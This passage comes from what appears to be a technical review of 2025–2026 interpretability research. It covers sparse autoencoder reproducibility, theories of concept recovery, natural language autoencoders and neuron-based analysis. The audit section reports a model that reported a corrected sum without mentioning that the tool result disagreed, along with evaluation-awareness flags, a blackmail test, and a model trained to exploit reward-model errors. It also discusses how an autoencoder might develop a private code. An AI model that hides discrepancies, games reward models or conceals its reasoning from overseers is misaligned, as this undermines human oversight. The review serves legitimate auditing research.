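| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK | Same rule as Paulo and Belrose, but a run on 50 million activations against one on 500 million | 29% |

The 0.80 is an average similarity across pairs of latents, not a share of latents. The average would be about the same if every pair had a similarity of 0.80 or if 70% of pairs were identical and the other 30% had a similarity of 0.33. The 29% measures something different, because it comes from comparing a short run with a long one. It would be easier to interpret if we knew how well two runs of 500 million activations agree with each other.

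The 42% and 75% are more comparable, since both are shares of latents that recur in another run. Many-to-one matching explains little of the gap between them. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched to one-to-one matching, the sets of matched latents overlapped by 98%, and Paulo and Belrose also found that the matching method hardly mattered. The difference in training time would shift the gap in the opposite direction, because the Pythia dictionaries were trained on eight times as much data. The remaining possible explanations are the extra requirement that the encoders match, the wider dictionary, and the different model and location. Nobody has varied these one at a time across the two setups, so their separate effects are unknown.

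*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average similarity to the nearest latent, the share of latents with similarity above 0.7, and the share that passes the strict rule, all for the same dictionaries. Results would be much easier to compare across studies if more of them reported all three.

All three studies that compared seeds kept the order of the training data the same, so their figures measure only the effect of different starting weights. Two teams working separately would also have different batches and probably different text.

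### Making the runs agree

The most direct remedy is to train several dictionaries and keep what they have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues did it this way:

1. Put the decoder directions from several runs into one pool, leaving out any direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more to one already there.
2. Estimate how often each remaining direction reappears across the runs.
3. Start a new dictionary from the 16,384 directions that reappear most.
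4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

The new dictionary had far fewer unstable latents and explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Its automated interpretability score rose from 0.82 to 0.85, while its scores on two SAEBench tests of removing concepts fell slightly. Even pools from only four runs supplied mostly reproducible directions. However, using several runs multiplies the compute needed for training, and the method may discard rare concepts that only some runs find. Some latents became less reproducible during the final training, so the less stable directions seem to be useful for reconstruction.

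A cheaper approach changes the encoder. In an ordinary SAE, a latent's encoder row w and decoder direction d can drift apart, which gives training more ways to reach a similar loss. *Aligned Training* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) forces their dot product to be 1 by computing the encoder row as

w = v + ((1 − v · d) / ‖d‖²) d

where v is an ordinary trainable vector. When a latent has the value f, the encoder then reads that latent's contribution to the reconstruction back as exactly f, before the bias. The encoder can still respond to anything perpendicular to d, so it can learn to correct for interference.

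In tests on Gemma 2 2B with 65,536 latents, this constraint made dictionaries from different seeds more similar throughout training. It also improved reconstruction in most comparisons and left almost no dead latents, which may explain part of the increased similarity. It needs no extra runs or settings, so it looks like the most practical of these remedies, though the tests cover only two small models. It doesn't rule out absorption, because the "starts with S" latent in the earlier example, which doesn't activate on "short", already meets the constraint.

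A third proposal, archetypal SAEs, requires every decoder direction to be a weighted average of reference points drawn from the data, usually the centers of clusters of activations. Fel and colleagues introduced the method for vision models in 2025. The resulting dictionaries were very similar across runs, but *Ablating Archetypes* attributes this to the starting point. Every run began with the same cluster centers as its decoder directions, so the dictionaries were identical before training.

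To test this, Brzozowski and Chung trained archetypal SAEs on Pythia-160M from different random starts. Over 50 million tokens, the average distance between two dictionaries (1 minus the similarity of nearest neighbors) fell from about 0.88 to 0.35. For ordinary TopK dictionaries, it fell to 0.17. In another experiment, an ordinary TopK dictionary that started from the shared cluster centers was more reproducible than the archetypal one and explained more variance (91% compared with 76%). Brzozowski and Chung tested only one layer of one language model and a small set of images, and they did not search for the best settings, but their results give little reason to think that the anchoring itself makes dictionaries more reproducible.

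They also found that cosine similarity can mislead when activations all share a large constant offset, because the cluster centers then point in similar directions whatever else they represent. Subtracting the offset reduced the average similarity between different centers from 0.36 to almost zero.

Shared starting weights can also distort other comparisons. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind that every dictionary in the original Gemma Scope collection began from the same seed. An earlier study had matched latents between neighboring layers in that collection, and the shared seed may explain some of its success.

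*Beyond SAEs* (2026) attributes part of the disagreement between runs to the encoder's rough estimates, which training uses each time it adjusts the directions. Replacing the encoder with a separate search for the best sparse code of each activation made both directions and codes more consistent across seeds. More consistent results are not necessarily more accurate, however, and matching pursuit, which also searches for sparse codes, recovered the true features poorly in *SynthSAEBench*.

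### Consistency as a standard measurement

Song and colleagues want researchers to routinely report agreement between seeds, broken down by how often latents are active. Their main practical argument is that naming latents takes a lot of work, and nobody can reuse the names if the next run produces different latents. They also found that latents with similar directions usually have similar meanings. When a language model rated how similar the descriptions of paired latents were, pairs with a directional similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3 out of 10, and those below about 0.11 averaged 1.7.

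Whether training runs learn the same dictionary matters more for some uses than others. Someone looking for patterns in headlines can check each hypothesis without the latent that suggested it, so it does little harm if other runs don't learn that latent. But a claim that the model itself uses a certain feature is much weaker if the feature depends on the random seed.

A consistency score can also understate or overstate how well a dictionary recovers the true features. In one of Song's artificial tests, a dictionary had 160 latents for 80 true features. Every feature had a close match, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the consistency score between two runs was only 0.77 because their spare latents differed. When a wrong dictionary has a lower loss than the right one, as with absorption or too low an L0, every run may produce the same error.

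Measuring agreement between runs normally requires at least one more training run. Lim and Dasari (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, found that six statistics that take little compute predict well, from a single TopK run, which latents will recur. Crowding was the best single predictor. Latents with many close neighbors in their own dictionary were more likely to reappear than isolated ones. Part of this effect may come from how latents are matched, since a crowded region offers more candidates for a match.

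## When theory says concepts can be recovered, 2025 to 2026

Two training runs can learn the same dictionary and both be wrong. To show that a dictionary has the right features, researchers need to make assumptions about what activations contain and prove that only one set of features fits those assumptions. Since 2025, some researchers have studied what a model's activations must contain as a result of next-token training. Others have assumed that activations are sparse sums of features and studied which of those features a dictionary will find.

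### What next-token training puts into the activations

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, begin with a simple model of where text comes from. Hidden concepts z, such as topic, tense and language, generate both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = sum over z of p(x | z) p(y | z) p(z)

Each concept has a finite number of possible values, and concepts can depend on one another in any way. The language model sees only the text. It turns the context into a vector f(x), the activation after its last layer, and scores each token by the dot product of f(x) with that token's own vector g(y). The argument then goes like this:

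1. Assume that training has succeeded completely, so the model's next-token probabilities are the true ones.
2. Take two tokens, y₁ and y₀, and compare their log-probabilities. In the language model, the difference is (g(y₁) − g(y₀)) · f(x).
3. Write the same difference in terms of the hidden concepts. It is a weighted sum of the values log p(z | x), plus a constant and a remainder.
4. Repeat this for as many pairs of tokens as f(x) has dimensions, and solve for f(x).

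If the remainder is negligible, the result is

f(x) ≈ A [log p(z | x)] + b

where the bracket lists the log-probability of every combination of concept values, A is a fixed matrix and b is a fixed vector.

For a single yes-or-no concept, this means the activation moves along a line in proportion to the log-odds. If the probability that a text is French rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and then to 0.999, the log-odds go from 2.2 to 4.6 to 6.9, so the activation moves about the same distance each time. This would explain why linear probes work. It would also explain why the difference between the activations for "king" and "queen" resembles the difference for "man" and "woman", since gender is the main thing that changes in both pairs.

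Liu and colleagues checked this on 27 concepts, using word pairs such as "accept" and "accepted" or "actor" and "actress". For each concept, they computed the average difference between the paired activations and separately trained a linear probe. In Llama 2 and Pythia models, each probe aligned much more closely with its own concept's average difference than with those of other concepts.

The formula is hard to use for finding concepts, though, because its list covers combinations of concepts. Five yes-or-no concepts have 32 combinations, and 30 have more than a billion. To get the probability of one concept, you must add the probabilities of all the combinations that include it, and no linear operation on their logarithms can do that.

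### From combinations to single concepts

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, a follow-up with the same lead author, replace the combinations with single concepts. They assume that the context leaves almost no doubt about any concept. The concepts are then nearly independent given the context, so the log-probability of a combination is roughly the sum of the log-probabilities of its parts:

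f(x) ≈ A [log p(z₁ | x), log p(z₂ | x), …] + b

Five yes-or-no concepts now need only ten numbers. The theorem has three conditions:

- The differences between token vectors span every dimension of the activation.
- The context almost completely determines the concepts.
- Replacing one next token with another barely changes the probabilities of the concepts.

The condition on token vectors is mild, and the Pythia models nearly meet it. To check whether contexts determine concepts, the team trained probes on the 27 concepts and measured how uncertain the probes' predictions were. For the two larger Pythia models, the uncertainty was mostly below 0.15 bits per concept, compared with 1 bit for a coin toss. But these tests used single words that display the concept, such as "accepted" for the past tense. The theorem also requires the uncertainty over *all* concepts together to be small. If a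 text had 100 concepts with 0.1 bits each, the total could reach 10 bits, equivalent to choosing among about 1,000 equally likely combinations.

The condition on next tokens causes a more basic problem. Suppose half of all texts are French and there are only two tokens. "Le" comes next 80% of the time in French texts and 20% in other texts. If the context makes French 99.9% certain, the true log-odds of "le" are 1.38, but the linear formula gives 4.14. The true log-odds can never exceed ln 4, or 1.39. The theorem excludes this case because "le" gives too much information about the language.

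Now suppose that "le" has a probability of 51% in French and 49% otherwise, so that it barely helps identify the language. The true log-odds are 0.04 and the formula gives 0.14. The error is small, consistent with the theorem, but the formula's answer is more than three times the true value. The proof shows that the remainder shrinks to zero, but the same bound applies to the part that carries the concepts, so the proof doesn't establish that the concepts outweigh the remainder. The result is therefore better as motivation for a method than as evidence that activations have this form.

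### Concept Component Analysis

The method that follows from the formula looks much like a sparse autoencoder, but it puts the sparsity somewhere else. A concept with probability 0.99 has a log-probability of −0.01, and one with probability 0.01 has a log-probability of −4.6. A value near zero therefore means that the concept is *present*, and an ordinary penalty on large values would push every concept toward being present. Concept Component Analysis (ConCA) applies the penalty after converting the values back to something like probabilities:

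ẑ = normalize(W_enc f(x) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec ẑ + b_dec

loss = ‖f(x) − x̂‖² + α × sum of ln(1 + e^ẑ)

The team used softplus, ln(1 + e^ẑ), in place of the exact exponential e^ẑ, which it approximates when ẑ is very negative. The exponential made training unstable, and it gave worse results even when the team limited the activations to a safe range. The method uses no ReLU, and a normalization step rescales the values to reduce overfitting. ẑ can be greater than zero, although a true log-probability cannot.

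Liu and colleagues trained ConCA and three kinds of SAE on the last layer's activations, each with 32,768 latents. For each of the 27 concepts, they trained a probe with labels and found the latent whose exponential best matched the probe's output. These are the average correlations, using the version of ConCA that normalizes all the values together:

| Language model | ConCA | TopK | BatchTopK | P-annealing |
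|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

ConCA also had the highest correlations on 23 other concepts, such as politeness and sentiment. It scored highest again in an artificial test with five known concepts, with a correlation of 0.81 compared with 0.64 for an SAE.

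The comparison favors ConCA. The TopK autoencoder had to describe each activation with 32 active latents, while ConCA could use all 32,768 because none is forced to zero. Its lower squared error on Pythia-2.8B, 3.6 compared with 22.5 for TopK, is therefore expected. A latent that is always active can also follow a probe's output more closely than one that is zero on most words. With so many latents to choose from, some will match a probe's output by chance, especially for the concept that had only four word pairs.

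Results on practical tasks were less clear. On the 113 classification datasets from the 2025 probing study, with 4 to 128 training examples, probes on ConCA's latents often did better than probes on SAE latents, but the differences were not statistically significant. The ConCA probes also did better on nearly all of eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts.

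ConCA also isn't guaranteed to find the right concepts. If there are more concepts than dimensions, many lists of concept values give exactly the same activation. Sparsity can single out one of them if the matrix A has suitable properties, but the team acknowledges that nobody knows whether A has them.

### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, start by assuming those properties. (Peng also led the 2025 paper that argued for using dictionaries for discovery.) Their postulate is that every activation is an exact sparse sum,

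f(x) = A z(x)

with M directions in A and at most K positive entries in z(x). They call these features atomic. The directions must also be well separated, in the sense that any weighted sum of up to 2K of them has a length of at least γ times the length of the list of weights, for some fixed γ above zero. Two different sparse codes can then never produce the same activation. The three arrows in a plane satisfy this for K = 1, with γ = 0.71. They fail for K = 2, because all three together cancel out.

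An absent concept contributes exactly zero to a sparse sum, but in the log-probability formula behind ConCA, its activation keeps changing as the concept becomes less likely. For example, a fall in probability from 0.01 to 0.0001 changes the log-probability from −4.6 to −9.2. Researchers could test this difference by comparing texts in which a concept is unlikely with texts in which it is nearly impossible.

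From the postulate, Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary can be more economical. Suppose every set of K features occurs together at a wide variety of strengths, and another dictionary also reconstructs every activation exactly. Then:

- It can't manage with fewer than K active latents on every input.
- If it has M latents and uses at most K at a time, it is the same dictionary in a different order.
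- If it has fewer than M latents, some input needs at least 2K of them.

If a model had a million features with at most 50 active at once, removing even one direction from the dictionary would raise that maximum to at least 100. The theorem doesn't rule out larger dictionaries that also use at most 50 latents at once.

The earlier example of three colors and three shapes, where nine latents for combinations such as "blue square" were sparser than six separate ones, works only if blue and square always appear in the same proportion. If that proportion changes, for example to a strength of 1 for blue and 0.3 for square, a single "blue square" direction can't reconstruct the sum. The theorem doesn't contradict this example because it assumes that strengths vary freely, though nobody has shown how freely they vary in real models.

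### Why common features come first

Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than the number of features, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Peng and his coauthors therefore prove a second result, which they call the recovery principle. Let pᵢ be the share of inputs on which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents recovers feature i whenever

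pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

for some constant C. In other words, a feature has to be common compared with everything the dictionary has no room for. As m grows, T(m) shrinks and the dictionary recovers more of the list, starting with the most common features. The result also requires that every feature sometimes occurs without any given other feature, since no method could separate two features that always occur together.

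Suppose a feature's frequency falls as its rank to the power −2, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as common as the first. Measured against the most common feature, the total beyond rank m is then about 1/m. With 10,000 latents, T(m) is about 0.0001, and the condition becomes

1/i² ≥ C × 0.0001, or i ≤ 100/√C

Up to a constant factor, a dictionary with 10,000 latents is guaranteed to contain 100 features, and a dictionary with a million latents 1,000. The guaranteed number grows as the square root of the dictionary's size, so its share of the latents falls from 1% to 0.1%. More generally, if feature frequency falls as rank to the power −α, the guaranteed number grows as m^(1 − 1/α), where m is the number of latents. There is no such guarantee when α is 1 or less.

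In the published proof, the constant C is greater than 10^180 even when only eight features are active at a time, so the theorem guarantees nothing about any dictionary that could be built. It is useful because it predicts a pattern that researchers can look for. The authors say the bound is far from tight. In their simulations, which used 4,096 artificial features in 512 dimensions with eight active at a time, trained dictionaries recovered a much larger share of the features than the formula suggests. The authors proved restricted versions of the theorems themselves, then used AI to prove the final versions, and they provide proofs checked in Lean.

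### Do features persist in larger dictionaries?

Peng and colleagues tested the recovery principle's three predictions on two text-embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and Nvidia's llama-embed-nemotron-8b. These models turn a whole text into one vector, mainly for use in search. The team trained TopK dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million of these vectors. They increased the number of active latents, k, with dictionary size, from 32 for the smallest to 128 for the largest.

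If small dictionaries contain the most common features, larger ones should contain them too. The team tried to match each direction in the 4,096-latent dictionaries one-to-one with a direction in each of the five larger dictionaries, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. About 73% of the Gemini directions and 69% of the Nemotron directions had a match in all five. When the team compared activations on the same texts instead of comparing directions, the figures were 60% for Gemini and 66% for Nemotron.

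Larger dictionaries kept about as many broad latents as small dictionaries did and added many narrow ones. This is evidence against the idea that a larger dictionary simply splits every old latent into narrower ones. Clusters from the k-means algorithm did split that way, becoming steadily smaller as their number grew. The latents that persisted in the larger dictionaries also tended to be the common ones, as the theory predicts.

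The share that persisted was lower for bigger starting dictionaries. At 32,768 latents it was 49% for Gemini and 39% for Nemotron, even though these latents needed matches in only two larger dictionaries. Some of the failures to match are ordinary variation between runs, because only 55% of the Gemini latents had a match in a second dictionary of the same size trained with a different seed. Retraining the 4,096-latent dictionaries with k = 128 also lowered the share that persisted, from 73% to 59% for Gemini and from 69% to 64% for Nemotron.

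### Do different texts give the same features?

The theory also predicts that dictionaries trained on different texts will share the features that are common in both. The team split its data at random and, separately, by whether a dataset drew on Wikipedia. It then trained dictionaries with 16,384 latents on each part and on the full collection. Between 26% and 59% of the directions in one dictionary matched directions in another. For principal components, the share was at most 15% and usually close to zero.

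That is a large gap, but principal component analysis is an easy baseline to beat. When several directions have similar variance, a slight change in the data can rotate them into one another, so individual components are unstable even if the space they span is stable. A stronger test would repeat the experiment on an embedding model with random weights. If the dictionaries from that model also matched across datasets, much of the agreement would come from the texts rather than from what the model had learned.

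The team also compared the two embedding models with each other, a harder test because the models were built separately. About 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in each of the largest dictionaries had a match whose activations correlated at 0.7 or more. Matching latents responded to topics such as trade tariffs, mechanical bearings and comments in source code. These shared latents are unlikely to be accidents of one training run, but they make up only 8% of each dictionary.

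### How lost parents return

The third prediction concerns hierarchical concepts, where absorption occurs. The team extended the recovery principle to families with a parent feature and two children, exactly one of which is active whenever the parent is. They proved that a large enough dictionary has one latent that is active when the parent is present and one for each child.

Differences in strength again explain why this seems to contradict the earlier finding that absorption keeps the parent's latent from activating. A dictionary can absorb the parent only if the parent's latent equals the parent's strength minus the child's. If the two strengths are always equal, this difference is zero and absorption works perfectly. If the child is sometimes stronger, the latent would have to be negative, which ReLU doesn't allow. The theorem assumes that the child is regularly stronger.

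Suppose every text about pets is about a cat or a dog. The number of latents available for this family determines what the dictionary learns:

- With one latent, the best direction is a mixture, mostly "pet" with some "cat" and some "dog". It is active on every text about pets.
- With two, the best directions are "pet plus cat" and "pet plus dog". Neither is active on all pets, so the parent seems to have disappeared.
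- With three, the dictionary can store "pet", "cat" and "dog" separately, and the parent returns.

The team calls the mixed directions "molecules". The pair in the middle case uses only one latent per text, while the full set needs two, so a tight limit on active latents also favors molecules.

To look for this pattern, the researchers tested latents on words with known first letters, cities with known countries and continents, and species with known biological groups. They chose the best single latent for each category using half of each dataset and scored it on the other half. On average, recovery was best with 65,536 or 131,072 latents at every level of all three hierarchies. No dictionary could detect continents reliably until the researchers embedded questions such as "what continent is Lima in" instead of the city's name alone.

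Some letters showed the predicted dip. This table gives the share of words on which Gemini's best latent for "starts with a" was active:

| Latents | k | Words starting "ab" | Words starting "ap" | Words starting "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 32 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 32 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 128 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

With 2,048 latents, most of these words instead activated separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". The largest dictionary contained the parent latent and all of its children.

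But the largest dictionary also had four times as many active latents per text. When the team retrained smaller dictionaries with k = 128, the dip vanished, so the parents may have returned because of the higher k rather than the extra latents. Peng and his coauthors accept that splitting may mainly come from too tight a limit on active latents, consistent with 2025 evidence that a low L0 produces mixed latents. This suggests raising k before training a larger dictionary.

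Molecules may also explain some polysemantic latents. One latent in the 4,096-latent Gemini dictionary responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and a question about the robots in the *Transformers* films. The largest dictionary had separate latents for these. The team treated the largest dictionary's latents as stand-ins for the true features, but had no independent way to check this.

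The largest Gemini dictionary contained 114,762 pairs of latents that looked like a parent and child, such as "jazz" and "John Coltrane" or "potatoes" and "hash browns", so many broad latents stay active alongside narrower ones. The count is little help in estimating how often absorption still occurs, because the team kept only pairs in which the parent was active on most of the child's texts.

### How far the results reach

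All these experiments used embedding models, and the authors propose testing the activations inside a language model next. The two could differ greatly, because an embedding summarizes a finished text, while a residual stream holds information about the current token, its position and the prediction of the next one, and later layers still have to compute with it. The dictionaries were also trained on datasets that Nvidia had used to fine-tune the Nemotron model, so the results may not show how well the method works on unfamiliar text.

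The postulate may not hold inside a language model. If activations were exact sparse sums, a large enough dictionary with the right k could reconstruct them perfectly. But Gao and colleagues' formula for GPT-4 has an error floor that remains however many latents are added, and a higher k lowers it only slightly. That could mean that the true K is far higher than the values people use, or that part of the activation isn't a sparse sum, as would be the case if it held dense information such as a token's position.

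Curved concepts are less of a problem for the theory than they might seem, because a circle can come from ordinary features that tend to be active together. Peng and colleagues found that the values of twelve month-related latents were enough to reproduce the circular arrangement of the days of the year, though they chose these latents by inspection.

The theorems also assume that training comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible loss and that k equals the true K, which is unknown for real models. In the simulations, some error in k did little harm, but when k was far too low, latents responded to different inputs as the dictionary grew, even when their directions stayed similar. A real model's features may also be too crowded to meet the separation condition. That was probably the case in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial tests, where most designs recovered few features,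 so those failures don't contradict the theorem.

An experiment could settle some of this by varying dictionary size and k separately on a language model's residual stream. If the theory holds there, reconstruction error should approach zero at some value of k, and beyond that point larger dictionaries should keep the common features and add rarer ones. If the error stays well above zero at every k, the latents may still be useful, but the proof that only one set of features is correct would not apply.

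## Sentences and single neurons as alternatives to dictionaries, 2026

The recovery theorems all concern dictionaries that give each concept its own direction. In 2026, researchers at Anthropic tried describing whole activations in sentences instead, and researchers at Goodfire argued that a model's own neurons are readable enough to study directly.

### An autoencoder with text in the middle

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of active latents with a few short paragraphs of text. Their Natural Language Autoencoder (NLA) has two parts, which both start as copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer turns an activation into a description. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. With each activation x scaled to length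 1, the loss is

loss = ‖x − reconstructor(description)‖²

averaged over the descriptions that the verbalizer writes.

The verbalizer gets a fixed prompt that asks it to explain a vector, with the activation in place of one token's vector. An untrained copy of the model responds to this with nonsense, so training has two stages:

1. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbalizer learns to write these lists from the activation at the end of each passage, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the list.
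2. The verbalizer describes new activations, and reinforcement learning rewards descriptions from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation accurately. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary gradient descent.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning because no gradient can pass back through a choice of words. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation. If four descriptions give errors of 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.3, training makes the one with an error of 0.3 more likely and the one with an error of 0.5 less likely. A penalty limits how far the verbalizer drifts from its earlier style.

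The first stage typically explained 30% to 40% of the variance, and the finished NLAs explained 60% to 80%. Many sparse autoencoders fall in the same range, though the models and layers differ too much for a direct comparison.

### Whether the text means what it says

Reconstruction error can be low even when the text is unreadable. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 500-token description could encode more than 8,000 bits, so the two parts could in principle develop a private code. In some early runs without the first stage, the text became garbled while reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente's team found little sign of a code in runs that included the first stage. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the explained variance only slightly.

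The team also tested whether descriptions contained information that the activations should hold, such as a user's occupation when the conversation implied it. Scores on five such tests rose during training for three Claude models, which shows that training makes descriptions more informative, but some gains were small. On a classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability on that test came from the first stage. A language model reading the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the results don't show that a description tells you more than the text does.

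Editing a description is a better test of whether it captures something the model uses. Opus 4.6 usually completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The researchers took the description of the activation at the end of the first line and changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. When they made this addition large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house". But the method worked only about half the time, and replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6.

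The word "mouse" appeared in the edited text, so this edit might simply have promoted that word. In another experiment, a system prompt told Opus 4.6 that even numbers earned a reward, and the model answered 42 when a user asked for an odd number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced a direction that made odd answers more common. This edit avoids the problem because it didn't name any number.

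### Fluent descriptions with false details

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. For a passage on Korean history, one description named a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage didn't mention. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the quality of the writing declined.

Reconstruction gives only a weak incentive to get such details right. If the activation mainly represents "Korean royal records", a description that names the wrong book can still let the reconstructor produce nearly the right activation. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, losing a true claim hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. Claims about general themes were more accurate than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred in the descriptions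 of neighboring tokens were more likely to be true.

These checks only cover claims about the text, which anyone can read. Claims about the model's reasoning are harder to check, and they are the main reason to use an NLA. The verbalizer is a full language model, so it can infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A sparse autoencoder's encoder is too simple to do that, although people can still misread its latents.

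### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language, such as Russian. In one case, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian before the prompt reached its most obvious cue, the word "vodka", and long before the model wrote any Russian. The team therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples. This is strong support for the method because the confirmation came from the training data rather than from another description.

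In another case, the model called a faulty tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before calling the tool, and an attribution graph supported this.

The team also looked for signs of evaluation awareness, where a model treats a conversation as a test. They took 50 random tokens from each response and flagged the response if the description of any of those tokens referred to a test. This rule flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. It could easily have produced many false alarms. If 1% of descriptions mentioned a test by mistake, independently of one another, it would flag about 40% of responses.

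The rule flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of those 10, the model never wrote that it suspected a test. More realistic prompts generally lowered the rate, as did steering the model away from a direction that represents being tested. The rates are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model expects a test. In a test of whether the model would blackmail someone, the NLA revealed awareness of the test less often than the model's written reasoning did, because the 50 tokens usually fell outside the relevant sentences.

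The team also repeated the 2025 auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that exploited supposed errors in reward models, which it had learned about from invented research documents. An AI agent with an NLA could identify the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help. Their latents showed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the idea that connected them.

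However, the NLA started as a copy of the model that had been trained on those documents, so some descriptions may have come from what the verbalizer learned in that training rather than from the activation. Such descriptions would still help an auditor find the problem, but they would be weaker evidence about what a particular activation contained. The result also depended on the layer, since NLAs trained at a later layer didn't mention reward models.

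NLAs also require a lot of compute. Raising explained variance from 38% to 71% for Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors. Each description is about 500 tokens long, so describing every token in a text becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### Directions named by output tokens

Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) finds directions that already have names. It measures how a small change to an activation at one layer would change the model's final activation, at the same token and later ones, then averages the result over 1,000 prompts. This gives a matrix J for each layer. The direction for token t is

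vₜ = uₜJ

where uₜ is the row of the model's output matrix that scores token t. Moving an activation along the direction for "orange" therefore tends to make the model more likely to say "orange", now or later. The averaging matters because a direction might promote a word in one prompt for reasons that apply only there.

These directions form a dictionary with one entry per vocabulary token, and no one has to train or label it. Gradient pursuit then expresses an activation as a sum of at most 25 entries. This is the search step of classical sparse coding, with the directions fixed in advance.

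The sums never captured more than 10% of the variance, but the part they captured strongly affected the model's answers. In one test, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Swapping the "soccer" direction for the "rugby" one changed its answer to "rugby". The researchers also built concept directions from activations on prompts such as "Tell me about lightning" and split each into a part made of token directions and a remainder. Swapping the first part put the new concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder, even though the first part held only 6% to 7% of the variance.

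Some of this follows from the method, which selects directions for their effect on output. The method also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. It has no random starting weights, so it avoids one source of disagreement between training runs. But its directions depend on the text used for averaging, as Elie found in *J-space, open models*, a set of experiments that an AI agent ran almost on its own.

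A direction that passes a steering test may not represent a single concept. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained one vector that steered a model toward four different tasks at four different strengths. He searched for a vector with this property, so ordinary concept directions may not behave this way. Still, his result is a reason to test a direction at several strengths before naming it, whether it comes from a sparse autoencoder or from output tokens.

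### The case for single neurons

Researchers turned to dictionaries largely because neurons seemed unreadable. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, Cammarata argues that they misread the evidence. Some of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an older image model whose last layer had almost no readable neurons. When he retrained it with later architectural improvements, keeping the size and training data the same, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. He therefore attributes the unreadable neurons to the old design rather than to a shortage of neurons.

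He also trained versions that varied 300-fold in size. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as cars in general rather than particular kinds of car. Under superposition, we would expect smaller networks to pack unrelated concepts together. This result is his most direct evidence against superposition in neurons, though it comes from image models.

For language models, he counts the two signs of a neuron separately. Neurons in many recent models multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

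neuron value = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are learned directions, and SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU. If g · x is 3, the neuron's value is about 5.7 when u · x is 2 and about −5.7 when u · x is −2. The two cases add opposite vectors to the residual stream, so they can serve different functions. Cammarata calls them the neuron's poles.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Neurons scored far lower in the 2023 ratings, but those ratings covered a tiny one-layer model and counted weak activations. The new estimate depends on how many weak activations you include and on what counts as one job.

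Cammarata thinks most apparent mixtures arise when a neuron's function expands during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call them unrelated. The 90% figure would be more convincing if raters who didn't know the hypothesis had judged which functions were related.

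### Sparsity, roles and descriptions

In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router chooses a few small MLPs, or experts, for each token. On every token, they kept the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. This raised the next-token loss by 2.9%.

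This is a small loss for a change to every layer at once. When Anthropic's 18-layer model ran on transcoder reconstructions alone, its next token changed on half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. But it had only 88 latents per token, while Goodfire's test kept 320 neurons in each layer. Goodfire's test shows that a minority of neurons matter on any one token, but not that a person can understand them.

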